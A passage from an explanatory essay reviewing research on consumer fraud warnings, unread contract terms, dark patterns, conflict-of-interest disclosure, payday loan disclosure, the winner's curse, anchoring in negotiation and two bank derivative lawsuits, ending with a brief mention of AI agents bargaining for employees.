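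Daniel listened to a shop assistant's warning, while Mr Lee rejected warnings from a bank president and a federal agent. Timing may explain part of the difference, since Daniel had been on the telephone for a short time and Mr Lee had been in the relationship for months. It can't explain all of it, because Mr Lee also had signs of early cognitive decline and depression. The Association for Psychological Science's *To Fight Fraud, Psychological Scientists Issue a Call to Arms* quotes a commentary by Jacob Stanley and David Smith, who argue that vulnerability "unfolds over time" and want researchers to study scams as they happen. If they are right, the same person could heed a warning in the first ten minutes of a scam and reject it a month later.

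### Warnings people stop reading

A customer who makes 200 transfers a year and sees a fraud warning on every one may never encounter a fraud. After enough harmless payments, they learn that the warning means nothing and tap through it. Axiom Economics calls this cognitive fatigue and "muscle memory". It recommends showing warnings only on payments that look risky because of the amount, the recipient or the stated purpose. It also suggests warning people before they decide to buy, for example on the marketplace where they find a laptop.

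The case for targeting is sensible but not well tested. Axiom Economics relies on evidence of fatigue from other kinds of decision and says only that fatigue could also affect payments. Its main example of targeted payment warnings is the experiment by Akesson and colleagues, in which removing unnecessary warnings did not reduce fraud until the researchers added the buttons. But the experiment used three imaginary payments in one sitting, which can't reproduce a habit built up over years. A trial in a live banking app would be more convincing, but Akesson and colleagues estimate that it might need many millions of payments, because frauds are rare and banks don't detect them all.

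The wording of a warning matters as well as its frequency. Hanoch and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Wen and colleagues, who interviewed fraud victims and then tested several versions of a warning. The most effective warnings appeared just before the person authorised a suspicious payment and stated that this particular transaction was very likely deceptive, while "Beware of fraud" was less effective. A general warning message to 11,447 Danish bank customers had no effect on how many later became victims.

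### When banks blamed customers for ignoring warnings

Under the 2019 code, banks had to refund blameless victims, but customers were not supposed to ignore effective warnings. Which? heard from people whose banks had refused a refund purely because they had gone ahead with the payment after a warning. Lloyds refused to refund the customer who had lost almost £33,000, saying that she had not done enough to verify the text or the caller, but it didn't explain what would have been enough.

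Which? argued that banks couldn't justify these refusals until they had shown that their warnings were effective. Psychologists it consulted doubted that the warnings worked. Three researchers at Huddersfield Business School thought a warning without specific instructions was very unlikely to influence anyone. Patrick Fagan, a consumer psychologist, suggested that warnings may come too late, when the victim is already dealing with the fraudster.

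The refusals also gave banks a poor incentive. If showing a warning could shift a loss on to the customer, a bank had a reason to show one for every payment, whether or not anybody read it, and frequent false alarms cause fatigue. A bank that expected to bear the loss would have more reason to find out which warnings stop payments.

The Payment Systems Regulator's *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception Guidance* (2023) sets out how refunds work under the mandatory scheme that began in October 2024. A bank can't refuse a refund because the customer ignored a "boilerplate" warning or one that appears on most similar payments. A warning counts only if it concerns the particular customer, scam and transaction, and clearly assesses how likely the payment is to be fraudulent.

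Even then, going ahead does not automatically count as gross negligence, and the bank has to prove that it does. The bank must consider how complex the scam was and whether the customer was "in thrall of a scammer". If a customer falls for similar scams repeatedly, the bank should consider whether this shows vulnerability before it blames carelessness. Payment firms rejected 3% of claims between October 2024 and March 2026 because the customer had not taken enough care (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). That includes carelessness in making the claim itself, so at most 3% of claims were rejected because the customer ignored a warning.

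## Do disclosures help people who sign contracts or take advice?

A British bank can no longer refuse a refund just because the customer tapped through a standard warning. In US contract law, by contrast, people who sign or click generally accept a seller's standard terms even if they never read them, provided the terms are reasonable. Lawmakers have often responded by making sellers disclose more, and they also require disclosure from advisers who earn commissions. Disclosure helps only if people read it and can use what they learn.

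### Who opens the licence

Most software comes with a licence that sets out what the buyer may do with it and what the seller owes them if it fails. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, measured how many shoppers look at these licences. They used January 2007 records from American households that had agreed to let a research company log every web page they visited. The records covered 66 companies that sold software or gave it away online, all of which posted their licences on their websites without making buyers click to agree.

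Many visitors to a software company's site do not plan to buy anything, so the researchers counted shoppers in several ways. They treated a licence as opened if it was on screen for at least one second.

| Shoppers counted | Number | Opened the licence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to sellers, two or more pages viewed | 120,545 | 55 | 0.05% |
| Visits to sellers, five or more pages viewed | 67,769 | 50 | 0.07% |
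| Visits to providers of free software, two or more pages viewed | 28,007 | 40 | 0.14% |
| People who began to pay a seller during the month | 3,534 | 6 | 0.17% |

The final version of the study, from 2014, covers 48,154 monthly visitors to 90 companies. Bakos and colleagues again found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence.

People who opened a seller's licence spent a median of 29 seconds on it and a mean of 47.7 seconds. The average licence was 2,277 words long, which would take an American adult eight to ten minutes to read. At that speed, a person could read about 130 words in 29 seconds, or 6% of the text.

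People say they are much more careful than this. In one survey that Bakos and colleagues cite, 60% of students said they skimmed a standard contract or read parts of it before agreeing. Some of them may have been thinking of leases or loans, which people have more reason to read than a software licence. Even so, what people say about their reading is unreliable.

Putting contract terms in plain view may do little to get shoppers to read them. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and academics that drafts model rules, recommended making software buyers click to show their agreement. *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2011) tracked visits by 47,399 households to 81 online software sellers and found that people were about 0.36 percent more likely to view a licence that required a click than one that was only linked from the page. Even if that means 0.36 percentage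 points, the more generous reading, the click attracted fewer than four extra viewers per thousand shoppers.

Reading the terms didn't seem to change what people bought either. In *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, Marotta-Wurgler found that shoppers who read a licence were as likely to buy the product when its terms strongly favoured the seller as when they were more balanced. So few people read licences that a small effect would be hard to detect, but there is no sign that readers rejected products with bad terms in large numbers.

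### Why not reading can be reasonable

Suppose a licence takes ten minutes to read and a shopper values their time at $30 an hour, so reading it costs them $5. If a harsh clause has a 1% chance of costing them $200, the average loss is $2. Reading would cost more than it saved even if the seller agreed to delete the clause, which sellers almost never do. The shopper can only go without the product or spend another $5 reading a competitor's licence, which may contain the same clause.

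The few people who did open licences behaved roughly as this reasoning predicts. Bakos and colleagues found that these readers were more likely to open the licences of small companies and of free software, where they had more reason to be suspicious. The time needed for reading also adds up across all the contracts a person accepts. McDonald and Cranor estimated in 2008 that reading the privacy policies an average person encounters would take 244 hours a year, or about 40 minutes a day.

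People who don't read contracts can avoid overpaying by assuming the terms are harsh, but this doesn't get them fair terms. Suppose a program is worth $50 to buyers with harsh terms and $65 with fair ones, and fair terms cost the seller an extra $10 per copy. Both sides would gain if the seller offered fair terms and charged, say, $12 more. But buyers who don't read can't tell which terms they are getting, so they will pay only $50 either way. A seller who offered fair terms would spend the extra $10 per copy without being able to raise the price. Every seller therefore uses harsh terms, as the buyers assumed.

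Buyers who can't judge a contract's terms are in the same position as buyers in Akerlof's used-car market who can't judge a car's condition. Their suspicion stops them from overpaying, but it doesn't get them the terms they would have preferred. When the program they bought fails, a buyer who expected to have no right to a refund is no better off than one who never thought about it. These buyers would learn nothing new from a notice that standard terms usually favour the seller, because they already assume it.

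### Can a few readers protect everyone else?

Defenders of unread contracts rely on the informed minority argument. Schwartz and Wilde (1979) pointed out that a seller usually can't tell which customers have read the terms. If enough readers would refuse a bad contract, the seller has to offer everyone a good one, so people who never read the terms benefit too. American courts have relied on similar reasoning. In 1996, Judge Frank Easterbrook enforced a licence sold inside a software box, on the ground that competition between sellers protects consumers.

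The number of readers needed to make a seller offer good terms depends on what those terms cost. Suppose a seller has 1,000 customers who each pay $50 for a program that costs almost nothing to copy. If two of them read the licence and refuse to buy, the seller loses $100. Bakos and colleagues estimate that a year of maintenance and support, one of the main benefits a licence can include, costs around 20% of a program's price. Providing it to everyone would cost this seller $10,000, which would be worthwhile only if at least 200 customers would otherwise read the licence and leave. That is 20% of customers, about 200 times the share of shoppers who open a licence.

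The 20% is a rough estimate based on what companies charge for separate support contracts. A cheaper improvement would need fewer readers, but if one shopper in a thousand reads the terms, it would have to cost less than 0.1% of the price. The calculation also assumes that every reader leaves when the terms are bad, but the readers in Marotta-Wurgler's research bought just as often.

Shoppers could also learn about licence terms from a reviewer or journalist who had read them, and one careful reader could inform thousands this way. Bakos and colleagues looked for visits to 25 popular websites that might discuss the terms. In 148,552 shopping sessions, they found three visits to a page with information about licences.

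Something does seem to restrain sellers. Marotta-Wurgler's earlier study of 647 software licences found that nearly all were harsher on buyers than the law's default rules, but not all went as far as the law allows. Bakos and colleagues suggest that companies may worry about their reputations. This worry would restrain them only if customers who find out about a bad term complain, and fine print can discourage them from complaining.

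### Fine print that contradicts the seller

A salesperson can contradict what the written terms disclose. For more than two decades, the American company Vertrue sold buying-club memberships by telephone, describing them as risk-free or as a free trial. Under the fine print, the company would keep charging customers who didn't cancel in time. A court eventually ordered it to repay nearly $30 million to more than 500,000 people.

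Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, asked how people react when they discover that a contract they signed contradicts what the seller told them. In their main story, based on a real case, William takes out a car loan after a salesperson tells him that the payment plan has no fees. He then finds that he is paying $2.99 with every instalment, and that the fee is in the contract he signed without reading.

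Among people without legal training, 84% agreed that a court would probably make William pay, and 62% agreed that he had consented to the fees. Only 32% thought it would be fair to make him pay. Lawyers and law students from Harvard and Yale had similar views on fairness, but only 51% of them expected a court to enforce the fees. In the real case, the FTC had secured $1.5 million in refunds from the loan company.

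In the next experiment, 100 people said what they would do in the customer's position. Half read the story above, and the others read a version in which the salesperson told the same lie but the contract didn't mention fees. Of this second group, 15% said they would just pay and 57% mentioned legal action. Of those who read that the fine print disclosed the fees, 73% said they would just pay and 10% mentioned legal action. The customer hadn't read the contract in either version, so the disclosure didn't help anyone avoid the fees and only made people less likely to say they would object.

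A third experiment added a version in which the fee was in the fine print but the seller had not lied about it. Each participant read three stories, and the table shows how many said they would take some action to dispute the fee.

| Story | Seller lied, contract silent | Seller lied, fee in fine print | No lie, fee in fine print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car loan | 65% | 38% | 35% |
| "Unlimited" phone plan | 69% | 52% | 25% |
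| Mortgage | 63% | 26% | 23% |

Furth-Matzkin and Sommers conclude that once a fee is in writing, it hardly matters to people whether the seller lied about it. This holds for participants' views on whether the customer was bound to pay, but less so for what they said they would do. The lie raised the share who would dispute the phone charges from 25% to 52%. The fine print had a clearer effect, making people less willing to act in all three stories.

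Some of this resignation may be realistic. The mortgage story comes from a case that the borrowers lost because the court held that they had an obvious duty to read the documents, though in the case behind the phone story, a California appeals court sided with the customer. People can complain to a manager without having a legal case, but in the second experiment the fine print cut the share who would make this kind of complaint from 32% to 8%. If real customers behave the same way, dishonest sellers risk less damage to their reputations than defenders of unread contracts suppose.

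These are only stated intentions about other people's losses, and Furth-Matzkin and Sommers suspect that people overstate how readily they would act. In a final experiment, they told some participants that the law in William's state might let him escape a contract if he had relied on a seller's deceptive statement. This changed participants' views of the contract but did not completely undo the effect of the fine print. Telling people about a right to complain may therefore be more useful than adding another clause to the contract, especially if they are told when they discover the charge.

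### Designs people can see and still obey

Online sellers can also steer customers through a screen's layout and wording. Researchers use the term dark patterns for designs that push people into choices they would not make if fully informed and free to choose. Examples include a pre-ticked box, a pale grey cancel button, and a refusal option that reads "No thanks, I like wearing lame clothes".

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2019), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested how well dark patterns work by offering people a dubious identity-theft protection service. Participants who saw mild dark patterns were more than twice as likely to sign up as those who saw a neutral offer, and those who saw aggressive ones were almost four times as likely. According to University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed their own money was at stake, although the researchers never charged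 anyone and told them the truth afterwards.

The aggressive designs produced more sign-ups than the mild ones, even though they are easier to notice, which suggests that noticing a design isn't enough to resist it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noticing, however, because the aggressive designs also put more obstacles in the way of refusing. They made people angrier too, so a company that wants to keep its customers may prefer the mild designs.

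*I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it* (Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 406 British adults. Most agreed that online designs influence their choices, but on average they were unsure whether this influence could harm them. As with fraud, they were more worried about other people than about themselves.

The researchers then showed participants ten screens, nine of them with dark patterns, for 10 to 40 seconds each and asked what might influence their behaviour. About 59% of participants identified the trick in at least five of the nine. After explaining each design, the researchers asked participants how much they agreed that it was likely to influence them, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

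| Design | Recognised it fully | Average rating of its influence |
|---|---|---|
| "Only 2 rooms left" and similar messages | 84% | 0.39 |
| Shaming people who decline | 71% | −0.85 |
| Next episode plays automatically | 49% | 0.72 |
| Ways to leave hidden behind a "disable account" button | 16% | 0.36 |
| Must accept all terms at once to continue | 14% | 0.36 |

Nearly everyone recognised the hotel site's scarcity claims as a tactic, but they expected these claims to influence them about as much as designs that few people recognised. This makes sense, because recognising the tactic doesn't tell a traveller whether only two rooms are really left. If so, waiting could be a mistake. Shaming is easier to dismiss, since people who see through the insult lose nothing by ignoring it. People who must accept every term to use a service gain nothing by recognising the design unless they can do without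 the service.

Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues found that general awareness of manipulation made no difference, on average, to how strongly people expected nine manipulative designs to influence them. People who recognised more of the designs gave slightly lower ratings. The researchers estimated that someone who spotted all nine would rate their influence about half a point lower per design, on a scale four points wide, than someone who spotted none. Teaching people to recognise specific tricks may therefore help, as it does with phishing emails. But the study recorded people's own guesses, not what they bought or agreed to, and someone who is good at spotting tricks may simply be overconfident about resisting them.

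### Advice from someone with a conflict of interest

Clients are supposed to allow for an adviser's commission once they know about it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether they do by asking people to estimate the value of jars of coins seen only briefly and from a distance. Each person received advice from someone who could examine the jar closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. One group of estimators knew that their advisers were paid more for high estimates.

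Advisers exaggerated more when their conflict of interest was disclosed than when it was hidden. Clients who knew of the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may inflate their figures to offset the discount they expect, and that disclosure may ease their consciences because the client has been warned.

The following invented figures for a jar worth $18 show how a client can become more sceptical and still end up further from the truth.

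| | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser's figure | $24 | $30 |
| Client subtracts | $2 | $5 |
| Client's estimate | $22 | $25 |
| Client's error | $4 | $7 |

Disclosure helps this client only if the amount they subtract rises by more than the adviser's exaggeration does. Here the client subtracts $3 more, but the adviser adds $6. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model doesn't have this problem because she knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation. A client who learns only that the adviser earns more from high estimates knows the estimate is biased upward but has to guess by how much. Shoppers who see a "Sponsored" label in AI shopping likewise learn that a seller paid for the placement, but not how much worse the product is.

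The experiment may exaggerate the problem because its advisers were strangers with nothing to lose, whereas a doctor or broker may want the client to come back. Disclosure may also discourage advisers from accepting payments they would be embarrassed to declare, but the advisers in this experiment could not turn their incentives down.

### Distrusting advice and following it anyway

Even a client who distrusts the advice may find it hard to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) had people choose between two lotteries, one clearly better than the other. An adviser recommended the worse one and stood to gain if they picked it. When the adviser disclosed this interest, people trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, and they followed it more often.

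Sah and colleagues explain this by arguing that turning down the advice after a disclosure can look like an accusation that the adviser is corrupt, whereas before it the client may simply have different tastes. Some clients also feel they should help the adviser earn the payment once they know about it. Kevin felt a similar pressure when he questioned the woman from the dating site.

The pressure fell when the disclosure came from a third party instead of the adviser, and when the adviser didn't know the client had been told. It also fell when people could decide in private or change their minds later. People still learned about the conflict of interest in all four cases, so the pressure fell because saying no was less awkward, not because they knew more or less about the conflict.

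An adviser who discloses a commission in person and then waits for a signature is therefore using a poor method, even if the disclosure is clear. A letter from an independent body before the meeting, followed by time to decide at home, would give the client the same information with less pressure. A right to cancel should also help, although people who have already signed may not get round to using it. The experiments involved small sums and advisers people had just met. Clients might feel more pressure with a family doctor they have known for years, and less when their life savings are at stake.

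### Telling borrowers what a loan will cost

A payday loan is a small, expensive loan that the borrower is supposed to repay from their next wages. Many borrowers can't, so they pay another fee to extend it. In *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing*, Bertrand and Morse (2011) tested whether clearer information about costs would change how much people borrowed, using a field experiment at a national chain of American payday lenders. Information that made people think about the costs over a longer period reduced their later borrowing.

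Suppose someone borrows $300 for two weeks at a fee of $15 per $100. The $45 fee may look reasonable in an emergency, and the equivalent annual rate of 390% is hard to relate to a household budget. If the borrower keeps extending the loan for twelve weeks, they will pay $270 in fees and still owe the original $300. A disclosure could help by showing the $270 next to the cost of another kind of credit, so that the borrower doesn't have to do the arithmetic.

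This disclosure is easier to use than the others. Borrowers don't have to find it in a long contract, estimate how much an adviser has exaggerated, or offend anybody by acting on it. They can borrow less or repay sooner without the lender having to change the terms. The disclosure also concerns a mistake that is easy to make, thinking about one fee at a time.

The result is especially valuable because Bertrand and Morse measured actual borrowing instead of intentions. It doesn't show whether people who borrowed less were better off, since some may have missed a bill or turned to another expensive lender. It also doesn't show how lenders would respond to a permanent rule. They could replace the fee with a charge that the disclosure doesn't cover, much as the fund company in Carlin and Manso's model changes its products once investors have learned to compare them.

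### The case against mandated disclosure

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the best-known general critique of mandated disclosure, law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that it has failed as a way of regulating. Their evidence comes from medicine and finance as well as contracts. They point out that hardly any men with prostate cancer work through the chances of success and the side effects of each main treatment, and that patients struggle with much simpler medical information. If people can't use detailed facts to make such a serious decision, there is little reason to expect them to study a software licence.

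They also stress that disclosures compete for a customer's attention. Each new one seems a small burden because it adds only a page to the form, but the customer has to deal with all of them. Lawmakers who consider one disclosure at a time can easily ignore the total, which for privacy policies comes to 244 hours of reading.

The critique is convincing for long standard contracts. The software studies supported one of its central claims, that people won't read terms merely because they are easier to find. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers' experiments cast doubt on the reply from supporters of better disclosure that it is at worst harmless, because an unread clause can leave deceived customers feeling that they have no right to complain. The experiments on advice suggest that disclosure can also lead advisers to exaggerate more and make clients feel more pressure to follow the advice.

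It is less convincing as a verdict on every disclosure. The payday lending experiment shows that a short, well-chosen statement of cost can change what people do. Some older evidence also suggests modest gains from the Truth in Lending Act, the American law that made lenders state the interest rate in a standard form. Bakos and colleagues cite a 1971 study in which the share of families who could accurately estimate the rate on their own loans rose from 14% before the law to 21% after it. The study did not establish whether the families who could estimate their rate had used it to compare lenders before they borrowed.

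## Why do negotiators lose to a side they know is better informed?

A payday borrower who sees the full cost of a loan can decide how much to borrow. Negotiators often have a harder task, because they have to name a price for something whose value only the other side knows. They usually realise the other side knows more, but most misjudge what this implies for the price.

### Acquiring a company

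*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) reprints a problem that William Samuelson and Max Bazerman published in 1985. A buyer is considering an offer for a company that is exploring for oil. Depending on what it finds, the company is worth between $0 and $100 a share to its present owner, with every value equally likely. It is worth 50% more to the buyer, who would run it better. The buyer has to make a single offer before the results are in. The owner will see the results before responding and will accept any offer that at least matches the company's value under the present management.

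A buyer who offers $60 for the company loses an average of $15 if the owner accepts. The owner accepts only if the company is worth $60 or less to the owner, and within that range its average value is $30 to the owner and $45 to the buyer. Most people instead reason that the company is worth $50 to the owner on average, and therefore $75 to them, so a price in between should leave both sides better off. Their mistake is to include values above $60 in the average, even though the owner would refuse to sell for $60 at those values.

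The same thing happens at any offer B up to $100. When the owner accepts, the buyer's average gain is

$$1.5 \times \frac{B}{2} - B = -\frac{B}{4}$$

so the buyer loses a quarter of the price.

| Offer | Chance the owner accepts | Average value to the buyer if so | Average loss on a purchase | Average loss per offer made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 20% | $15 | $5 | $1 |
| $40 | 40% | $30 | $10 | $4 |
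| $60 | 60% | $45 | $15 | $9 |
| $80 | 80% | $60 | $20 | $16 |
| $100 | 100% | $75 | $25 | $25 |

An offer above $100 always succeeds, but it buys a company worth only $75 on average. Every positive offer loses money on average, so the best a buyer can do is offer nothing. The buyer would have to double the company's value to break even. The arithmetic is the same as in Akerlof's used-car market, with one seller instead of many.

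Samuelson and Bazerman gave the problem to 123 people with no money at stake and to 66 who could win or lose money. According to Thaler, more than 90% of each group made a positive offer, and most offered between $50 and $75. They lost even though they had been warned about the gap in knowledge about as fully as an experimenter could warn them. The instructions had said that the owner would know the company's value, and had also said which offers the owner would accept.

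### Learning from losses

People can keep making a mistake after it has cost them money a few times, though economists often expect them to stop. Thaler describes a 1987 experiment in which 69 MBA students faced the company problem 20 times, playing for money. After each round they learned what the company had been worth and how much they had made or lost. Five of them learned to offer a dollar or less, starting on average in the eighth round. The others showed no sign of learning, and the average offer rose slightly towards the end.

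Grosskopf, Bereby-Meyer and Bazerman (2007), in *On the robustness of the winner's curse phenomenon*, tried to help people understand the problem by having them compare different versions of it, giving them a full history of their choices and results, and letting them play against a human instead of a computer. To the researchers' surprise, none of this helped.

Negotiators keep losing partly because the results of individual rounds are misleading. A buyer who keeps offering $60 gets no deal in 40% of rounds, makes a profit in 20% and loses money in the other 40%. Most rounds therefore do no damage, and the profitable ones seem to confirm that $60 is a good offer. *Overcoming the winner's curse* says the mistake persists partly because of this kind of ambiguous feedback.

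Professional experience helps, but only in familiar situations. Thaler describes an auction experiment in which managers of construction firms, who bid for contracts for a living, did no better than students. The researchers thought the managers had learned rules of thumb that worked in their own trade but didn't help in an unfamiliar auction. *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (Charness and Levin, 2009) cites a later study in which experienced dealers largely avoided the winner's curse in their usual role but often suffered from it in a new one.

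Large companies have made the same mistake for much higher stakes. When several firms bid for the same drilling rights, the winner tends to be the one whose experts were most optimistic. Thaler reports a 1987 analysis of 18 firms and consortiums that bid for oil and gas rights in the Gulf of Mexico. Twelve of them would have earned more by scaling down all their bids, and Texaco should have cut its bids to about a seventh of their size. In this analysis, the winner's curse reduced the firms' profits, but they still made money on average.

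### Thinking about what a yes would mean

One explanation for the curse is that people don't think about what the owner is thinking. If so, reminding them that the owner is well informed and self-interested might help. Charness and Levin tested this explanation by removing the owner. They showed students 100 cards face down on a screen, with values from 0 to 99. The students chose a bid and then a card. If the bid was at least as high as the card's value, they paid the bid and received one and a half times the value. Otherwise they paid and received nothing.

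The students still bid too much, although there was no opponent to misjudge. They failed at a more general task, which economists call contingent reasoning. They had to imagine that their bid had succeeded and work out what that implied about the card.

Charness and Levin then made the game easier. In one version, half the cards were worth 0 and half 99. They also gave some students longer instructions with more worked examples. The table shows the share of bids at zero, the only bid that doesn't lose money on average.

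| Version of the game | Shorter instructions | Longer instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 values, played first | 8% | 26% |
| 100 values, played after the two-value game | 21% | 40% |
| Two values, played first | 30% | 38% |
| Two values, played after the 100-value game | 33% | 59% |

Simplifying the game and explaining it both helped, but many bids were still too high. Partly understanding the game could even lead to larger losses. In the two-value game, most students saw that only bids of 0 or 99 made sense, but those who chose 99 lost about 25 on average, twice what they would have lost with a naive bid of 68 in the harder game.

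Finally, Charness and Levin did the contingent reasoning for people by presenting the two-value game to a new group as a choice between four gambles. One guaranteed a result of zero, and another gave an even chance of winning 49.5 or losing 99. Of these 46 people, 39 chose the guaranteed zero. In a similar set of gambles, 30 out of 40 chose the best one, so about 80% chose well overall. Most of the high bidders in the card game had evidently taken a gamble they didn't want because they hadn't realised what it was.

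The longer instructions may have taught people to stay out of the game instead of teaching them how to bid. Charness and Levin ran another version with cards worth 20 to 119, where the best bid was 40, which made a small profit, and any bid above 60 lost money on average. Students with the shorter instructions bid about 63 on average, and those with the longer ones bid about 68. Only 2% or 3% of bids in either group were exactly 40. This resembles the fraud training that made people more suspicious of every email without improving their judgement, though here the extra caution disappeared when the cautious choice was to bid low instead of not bidding.

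Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019), in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, found that uncertainty accounted for a substantial part of the difficulty of contingent reasoning. In their experiment, described in the working paper *Probabilistic States versus Multiple Certainties*, some people named a price for a single company that might have a low or a high value, while others named one price to offer two companies, one of each kind. The calculation is the same, but people did much better when both companies definitely existed. Esponda and Vespa (2024), in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, found that overbidding in auctions depends largely on whether the presentation directs people's attention to the cases where their choice matters.

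Buyers who are warned that the seller knows more must still do this reasoning alone. A question such as "If the seller accepts this price, what is it likely to be worth?" would probably help them more, as would a list of ten possible cars showing which ones the seller would sell at the buyer's price. None of these experiments tested such a prompt in a real negotiation, where the buyer would also know the range of values less precisely.

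### Warning people about anchors

Real negotiators usually exchange several offers, and the first number can pull later estimates towards it even when it carries no information. Psychologists call such a number an anchor.

In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) tested whether a warning removes this pull. They asked 408 students who knew little about the subject to estimate how many doctors the local phone book listed. Most of the students first copied down a high "ID number" and said whether the number of doctors was larger or smaller. The researchers warned some of these students that a number in their heads could affect their answers and asked them not to let this happen. They varied the warning's content and timing.

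| Group | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| No ID number | 219 |
| Warned that high numbers raise estimates | 487 |
| Same warning, naming the ID number as the danger | 539 |
| Same specific warning, after copying the ID number | 501 |
| Told, wrongly, that high numbers lower estimates | 641 |

Every group that saw the ID number gave significantly higher estimates than the group that didn't, whatever the warning said and whenever it came. The warnings did have some effect. One group's estimates averaged 745 before it heard about anchors, and it lowered them significantly when given the chance, but not enough to remove the anchor's effect. If 745 is what people say without a warning, the three correct warnings in the table removed a little under half of that effect. This figure is rough, because no two of the groups that saw the ID number differed significantly from each other.

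Wilson and colleagues argue that people can correct a bias only if they know it is there, want to remove it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their answers to adjust them. Their best warnings gave the direction but not the size. Clients in the coin-jar experiment likewise learned that their adviser gained from high estimates but had to guess how far to discount them.

In a smaller experiment, Wilson and colleagues tried to motivate people to be accurate by offering dinner for two for the best estimate of the number of doctors. The anchor's effect was as large as before, but people who could win the prize for this question thought the anchor had affected them less than it affected others. The warnings in the larger experiment had convinced students that anchors work, but they too rated other people as more susceptible than themselves.

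Knowledge does protect people. In another of the experiments, those who felt they knew the answer were not influenced by the anchor, presumably because they could rely on memory. There is reason for caution in applying these results to negotiations, because a seller's asking price, unlike an ID number in a question about doctors, may contain real information. A buyer who knows little about the market is right to give it some weight.

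### What preparation adds

*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) combined 374 results from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. Negotiators who made the first offer got terms 0.42 standard deviations better than those who didn't, which puts the average first mover ahead of about two-thirds of second movers. Among negotiators who reached a deal, ambitious first offers did better than moderate ones by 1.14 standard deviations, but they led to more breakdowns and left the other side less satisfied. The effects were smaller in negotiations over several issues.

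Negotiators who receive the first offer can remove the first mover's advantage by focusing on information that counters that offer. *First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) reports three experiments in which recipients did this. They focused on the opponent's alternatives to a deal in one experiment, the worst price the opponent would accept in another, and their own target price in the third. The advantage disappeared each time, both face to face and by email.

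The contrast with the ID-number warnings makes sense if an anchor works by changing what comes to mind. Petrowsky and colleagues describe a buyer who sees a townhouse listed at $750,000 and starts noticing features that would justify the price, such as the spacious yard and oak floors. A warning to beware of anchors doesn't give this buyer anything else to think about. A buyer who asks how long the house has been on the market, and what the seller will do if it doesn't sell, has some reasons to go lower.

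This kind of preparation needs information that the weaker side may not have. A buyer who badly misjudges the seller's lowest price may replace the seller's anchor with a bad one of their own. Making the first offer isn't a reliable remedy either. In a Columbia Business School article, Galinsky says that going first works best for people who know how much the market, the other side and they themselves value the item. The buyer in the company problem always makes the first offer but gains nothing from it, because the owner has better information when deciding whether to accept.

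### Two disputes over bank derivatives

Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as interest rates or share prices. Banks that sell them usually know much more than their clients about what the contracts are worth. The outcome of two court cases depended on what a bank owed a client who knew less than it did.

In 2005 Ille Papier-Service, a German supplier of washroom products, signed an interest rate swap with Deutsche Bank on a notional sum of €2 million. The bank would pay a fixed rate, and after the first year Ille would pay a rate that rose if the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates narrowed. In its presentation, the bank told Ille that it might have to pay more than it received and that its possible loss was "theoretically unlimited". The bank did not mention that the swap had a negative value of about €80,000 for Ille on the day it signed.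 The gap narrowed, and Ille had to pay more than half a million euros to get out of the swap.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for Ille in *Ille v Deutsche Bank* in March 2011 and awarded it about €541,000. The court held that a bank advising on such a complicated product must make sure the client understands the risk essentially as well as the bank does. The bank had to make clear that an unlimited loss could be real and ruinous, not just "theoretical". It also had to disclose the initial negative value, because it was on the other side of the bet and had set the terms in its own favour. These duties applied even though one of Ille's representatives was a trained economist.

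Ille had received a warning about the danger, but not the €80,000 figure that showed how far the terms favoured the bank. That figure would have given it something to bargain over or to compare with another bank's offer. Ille might still have signed, since €80,000 was only 4% of the notional sum and most of its eventual loss came from later changes in interest rates, which the figure did not measure.

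The Libyan Investment Authority, the country's sovereign wealth fund, was much less successful in London. In early 2008 it paid Goldman Sachs about $1.2 billion for nine trades that would pay off if the shares of companies such as Citigroup rose enough. The trades expired worthless in 2011. Goldman had given the fund documents setting out the terms, but had not told it how much profit the bank expected to make. The fund said that its inexperienced staff did not understand what they were buying, and that Goldman had won their trust with training, hospitality and an internship for a senior official's brother.

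Mrs Justice Rose dismissed the claim in *Libyan Investment Authority v Goldman Sachs* in October 2016. She found that the two had no more than a normal, cordial relationship between a bank and its client, and that Goldman's profits were not excessive for such trades.

Ille claimed that its bank had advised it badly, while the fund claimed undue influence and an unfair bargain. They also sued under different laws, so the results don't show that the right disclosure would have saved each client's money. But the cases do show how much a client's right to information can depend on the bank's role. A client who takes the bank's advice may have a right to learn how the bank has tilted the terms, while one who is simply buying may have to find out for itself, even if both sides know that the bank understands the product better.

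### Bargaining by AI agents

People who send an AI agent to negotiate may face a gap they can't see. In Project Deal, Anthropic had its Claude models interview employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then bargained on the company's messaging system without checking back with anyone. Each employee had $100 to spend, and in the version of the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

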